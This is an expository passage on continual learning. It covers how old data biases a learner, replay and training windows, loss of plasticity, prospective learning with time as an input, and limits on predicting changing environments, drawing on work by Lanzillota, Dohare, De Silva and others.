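With 12,000 steps, the measured lasting bias was indistinguishable from zero, so the theory predicts no critical duration here. Multiplying each difference by the number of steps gives the total saving per task, which rose from about 650 units to about 1,090. This saving would have levelled off if the restarting learner had finished learning, but its error was still falling at the end of every task. Both networks were fairly small and started from random weights. Restarting from a large pretrained model would probably be much less of a setback, so the result may overstate the value of old photographs for current systems.

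On the other two benchmarks, experience from earlier tasks hurt performance at the only task length tested. In the learning curves, the joint learner falls behind only after the early part of a task, so earlier experience might have helped if the tasks had been much shorter. However, none of the three benchmarks shows the effect changing from helpful to harmful.

The lasting bias does not explain all of the harm either. Lanzillota and colleagues estimate it at 0.252 for the robot tasks, enough to account for the whole difference, but at only 0.017 for the unrelated images, less than half of the difference. If the figures are comparable, the joint learner must also have learned new collections more slowly, probably because it spent part of every update on old images. In a simulation where successive tasks shared no features, old data could not conflict with new data. The joint learner still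 did worse when the tasks changed a lot, because it had too few updates left for the new features.

Something similar may have happened to the robot. The joint learner collected five times as much experience per round of training as the restarting learner, but divided it equally among all the tasks so far. So from the sixth task on, it had less new experience of the current task than the restarting learner did. Two tasks can also affect each other unequally. In tests with pairs of tasks, joint training helped with closing a drawer for almost every partner task, but usually hurt pushing an object. If joint training hurts one task but helps its partner, a trainer can teach the first task alone and then add the partner.

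### Changes that add and changes that contradict

Old data bias a learner mainly when the new task contradicts them. Cossu and colleagues in effect separate covariate shifts, which only add new inputs, from concept shifts, which change the correct answers for old inputs. A robot rewarded for touching one object can learn to avoid a different object and keep both lessons. If touching the first object starts to bring a punishment, the robot has to give up the old lesson. Continual-learning research has concentrated on the case where new lessons add to old ones. Research on data streams concentrates on adapting to the present, and its methods usually discard old knowledge even where it is still correct.

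Lanzillota and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately on a standard collection of small images. In one series of tasks, they scrambled the pixels differently for each task. In another, they mislabeled a share of each task's training images. Scrambling the whole picture produced a lasting bias of 0.001, indistinguishable from zero. Changing 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels produced biases of 0.014, 0.047 and 0.137.

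Replay, the most popular remedy for forgetting, mixes stored examples into the new training data. The joint learner is its most extreme form. Cossu and colleagues warn that when old and new examples contradict each other, replay can prevent the network from converging on any answer. They suggest storing different knowledge in different parts of the network, so that outdated knowledge can be left unused without being erased and used again if the old conditions return.

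### How far the environment moves

For a long sequence of tasks, the lasting bias depends on how far the tasks move from where they began. Suppose each task's best solution is a single number, and the joint learner settles on the average of all the solutions so far. In a bounded environment, the solutions vary independently around a fixed centre with variance 1. In a random walk, each solution differs from the last by a random step with variance 1. In a steadily moving environment, each solution is 1 higher than the last.

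| Environment | Squared distance from the joint learner's average to the current solution, after 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Random walk | 2.9 | 33 |
| Steady movement | 20 | 2,450 |

Lanzillota and colleagues prove the same pattern for models with many parameters and a quadratic error. The bias stays constant when the environment is bounded, grows in proportion to the number of tasks when the environment follows a random walk, and grows with the square of that number when the environment moves steadily.

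A restarting learner also has further to go as the solutions move away from its starting point. After 100 tasks of the random walk, the current solution is at an average squared distance of 100 from the start. If the error is half the squared distance and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the restarting learner accumulates about 263 units of error per task. The joint learner's bias adds half of about 33, or 16.4 units, at each training step. The critical duration is the ratio of the two, about 16 steps. Larger steps in the random walk would not change it, because they increase both errors in the same proportion. But how long the past stays useful does depend on how fast the learner learns. If each training step closed only a hundredth of the gap, the critical duration would be about 150 steps.

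Between the extremes, a learner can train on only the last W tasks, which involves the same trade-off as averaging daily readings. When the task follows a random walk, the best window is finite, and by the formula it should shrink with the square root of the task length. In the simulations it shrank faster, from 173 tasks when each task lasted one step to 17 at 10 steps, 2 at 100 steps and 1 at 1,000 steps. With these windows, the learner did at least as well as both extremes at every task length.

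Lanzillota and colleagues find that the shortest training window is best for steady movement and the longest is best for bounded environments. But their theorem about the critical duration implies that the longest window can be best in bounded environments only when tasks are short. If tasks last long enough, a learner that trains only on the current task reaches that task's solution, while one that trains on all of them stays near the centre. Lanzillota and colleagues also note that a fixed window fails if the pattern of movement changes.

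### Keeping the weights but not the data

The two extremes differ in two ways, since the joint learner keeps both its old data and its old weights. A learner with a window of one task keeps only the weights. This is ordinary fine-tuning, the option that uses the fewest resources in practice. In the random walk, this learner starts each task one step from the new solution instead of at a squared distance of 100, so it accumulates about 2.6 units of error per task instead of 263, and it has no lasting bias. Lanzillota and colleagues left testing fine-tuning on their benchmarks to later work, so their results don't show how much of the benefit with the photographs came from the old pictures and how much from the old weights.

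Neural networks fine-tuned on many tasks in sequence can lose plasticity, which means they become worse at learning new ones. The quadratic models cannot represent this, because in them the starting point affects how long a learner takes to reach a solution, but not how good the solution is. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024), networks with standard training gradually declined until they learned no better than a shallow network. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values, so that part of the network is always newly initialized.

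Resets were still the usual precaution against a loss of plasticity in the experiments of 2026. Lanzillota and colleagues gave the restarting learner new weights for every task partly for this reason. On the image tasks, their joint learner kept its weights, but they lowered its learning rate during each task and reset it to its maximum at the start of the next so that it could learn the new task quickly. On the robot tasks, they also cleared the record of past updates that the training method uses to set its step sizes. Each sequence had at most ten tasks, so these experiments did not test whether partial resets are enough over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

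Loss of plasticity is a different problem from forgetting. A network that has forgotten an old task may still relearn it as quickly as before, but a network that has lost plasticity does badly on a new task even if nothing in the old tasks contradicts it. More data from the old tasks would not help, because the problem is in the network rather than the environment.

### When the change has a pattern

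All the learners so far train on selected past tasks. In the steadily moving environment, even a learner with the shortest window starts each task one step behind. A learner that detected the regular steps could extrapolate from them, as with the steadily rising readings, and be right from the start of the task. Lanzillota and colleagues therefore propose a broader family of methods that train on a prediction of future tasks. The joint and restarting learners are special cases of this family.

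De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) develop this idea into a theory in *Prospective Learning*. A prospective learner outputs a sequence of rules, one for each future time, rather than a single rule. The measure of its success is its average error over the whole future.

In one experiment, the input is a positive or negative number. For 20 steps, positive numbers have label 1 and negative numbers have label 0. The labels then switch for 20 steps, and the two rules keep alternating. Over a long period, each input has each label half the time, so any fixed rule is wrong half the time, however much data the learner has. Standard methods, including one designed for continual learning without marked task boundaries, stayed near this 50% error rate. A network that also received the time as an input learned the alternation, and its error approached zero.

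The comparison puts the standard methods at a disadvantage, because De Silva and colleagues froze each learner's rule and applied it to the entire future. In practice, a learner could keep updating its rule. One that remembered both rules and switched whenever it made a mistake would be wrong only on the first example of each block, or 5% of the time. Modelling time removes these remaining errors and also allows predictions for dates when no recent labels will be available.

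Coverage fails completely when time is an input, because no future time occurs in the training data. De Silva and colleagues address this by encoding the time as a set of waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and more steps. The alternating rules repeat every 40 steps, and the wave with that period has the same value at step 1,000,010 as at step 10, a value that occurs many times in the training data.

This works only if the encoding suits the change. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared waves with powers of the time (t, t², t³ and so on). Waves did better on the alternating rules, while powers did better when the inputs and the boundary between the labels moved steadily in one direction, so that every step brought a new task. Each did poorly on the other's problem, so the designer has to know, or find out, what kind of pattern to expect. It also mattered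 where the time entered the network. In an image experiment by De Silva and colleagues, adding the time to the picture instead of to a late layer raised the error by almost 0.2.

Bai and colleagues also applied the idea to an agent that looks for food on a track with two patches. The patches take turns offering food for ten steps each, and the amount falls quickly after each patch opens. The best strategy is to leave a patch before its food runs out and reach the other just as it opens, which means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. An agent that received the time as an input learned this strategy, while a standard reinforcement-learning agent did not. Bai and colleagues call their results preliminary. Both studies also used simple environments with perfectly regular patterns, and few real changes are that regular.

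### What no learner can predict

De Silva and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a prospective learner's error approaches the lowest error any learner could achieve with the same past data. First, the sequences of rules available to the learner must include some that come arbitrarily close to the best one. Second, as data accumulate, the past error of every available sequence must become a reliable guide to its error over the whole future. The proof also assumes that the environment is one of a finite set of possible processes.

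The second condition is that the way the rule changes must stay the same for long enough to show in the data. As with the limit on drift, past data cannot guarantee this. For example, the first 1,000 steps of data would look the same whether the rules will alternate forever or stop alternating at step 2,000.

An environment can be unpredictable in the long run even when the process behind it is fixed and fully known. Suppose a label is either 0 or 1 and has a 90% chance of switching at each step. A learner that knows this and sees the current label can predict the next one with 90% accuracy, but its accuracy falls toward 50% for labels further ahead.

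| Steps ahead | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 51% |

The lowest possible average error over an infinite future is 50%. De Silva and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the near future in such cases. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the lowest possible average error is 36%. In their experiment, a learner that estimated the probability of a change from data came close to that figure.

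An error of 50% can therefore come from the learner or from the environment. When two opposite rules alternate, a fixed rule is wrong half the time, but a learner that models time can avoid all of these errors. With the randomly changing label, no learner can do better than 50% in the distant future. The lowest achievable error depends on the environment and on what the learner can observe, and a better method can remove only the error above it. Many environments combine predictable and random changes. In another experiment, the order of tasks was random, but a fixed timetable determined which tasks could occur. A learner that received the time came close to the lowest achievable error by learning the timetable, though it could not predict the random part.

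The two are difficult to tell apart in practice because a measured bias reflects both. Lanzillota and colleagues trained two versions of a network that could represent the same functions and differed only in how the size of their outputs and updates depended on the network's width. On the same kind of drifting task, one version had a lasting bias several orders of magnitude larger than the other's. Someone who measured only the worse version could easily conclude that the environment had changed too much for old data to be useful.

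### A small learner in a large world

A learner may have to keep adapting even if its environment never changes. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is that the world is too large for any limited learner to model completely, so the learner does better to track the part it is currently in. Lanzillota and colleagues trace this idea to 2007 work by Sutton and others on stationary environments.

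To predict well, a learner may have to keep changing its predictions even when its environment stays the same. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of 100,000 tiles and has to predict the colour of the next one. The tiles form blocks of 100, alternately black and white, and their colours never change. The robot can remember one colour and cannot tell where it is. If it always predicts the same colour, it is right half the time. If it predicts the colour of the last tile it saw, it is wrong only at the edge of a block, so it is right 99% of the time.

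This still requires some stability, since neighbouring tiles must usually have the same colour. If somebody shuffled the tiles, the last colour wouldn't help the robot predict the next, and it would be right only half the time again. The colours need to change slowly along the robot's path, which is the same condition as slow drift over time.

The robot follows a fixed rule, "predict the last colour", and only the content of its memory changes, as in the robot that tried a gentle push after a hard one had failed. One could say that this isn't really learning, but for a system this simple that is largely a question of definition. The distinction between updating memory and changing the rule matters more for a neural network with a limited memory of recent inputs. Once the useful information no longer fits in that memory, the network can retain it only by changing its weights, which requires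 the plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found networks can lose.

A learner may also have reason to forget when its tasks don't contradict each other. According to a theory by Kumar and colleagues, which Lanzillota and colleagues build on, a learner with limited computing power should keep only the information that helps it predict its future and discard the rest, even if the rest is still true. The larger the learner, the less it has to discard. A robot that knew its position and had room for a list of the 1,000 blocks could predict every tile correctly and would never need to adapt again.
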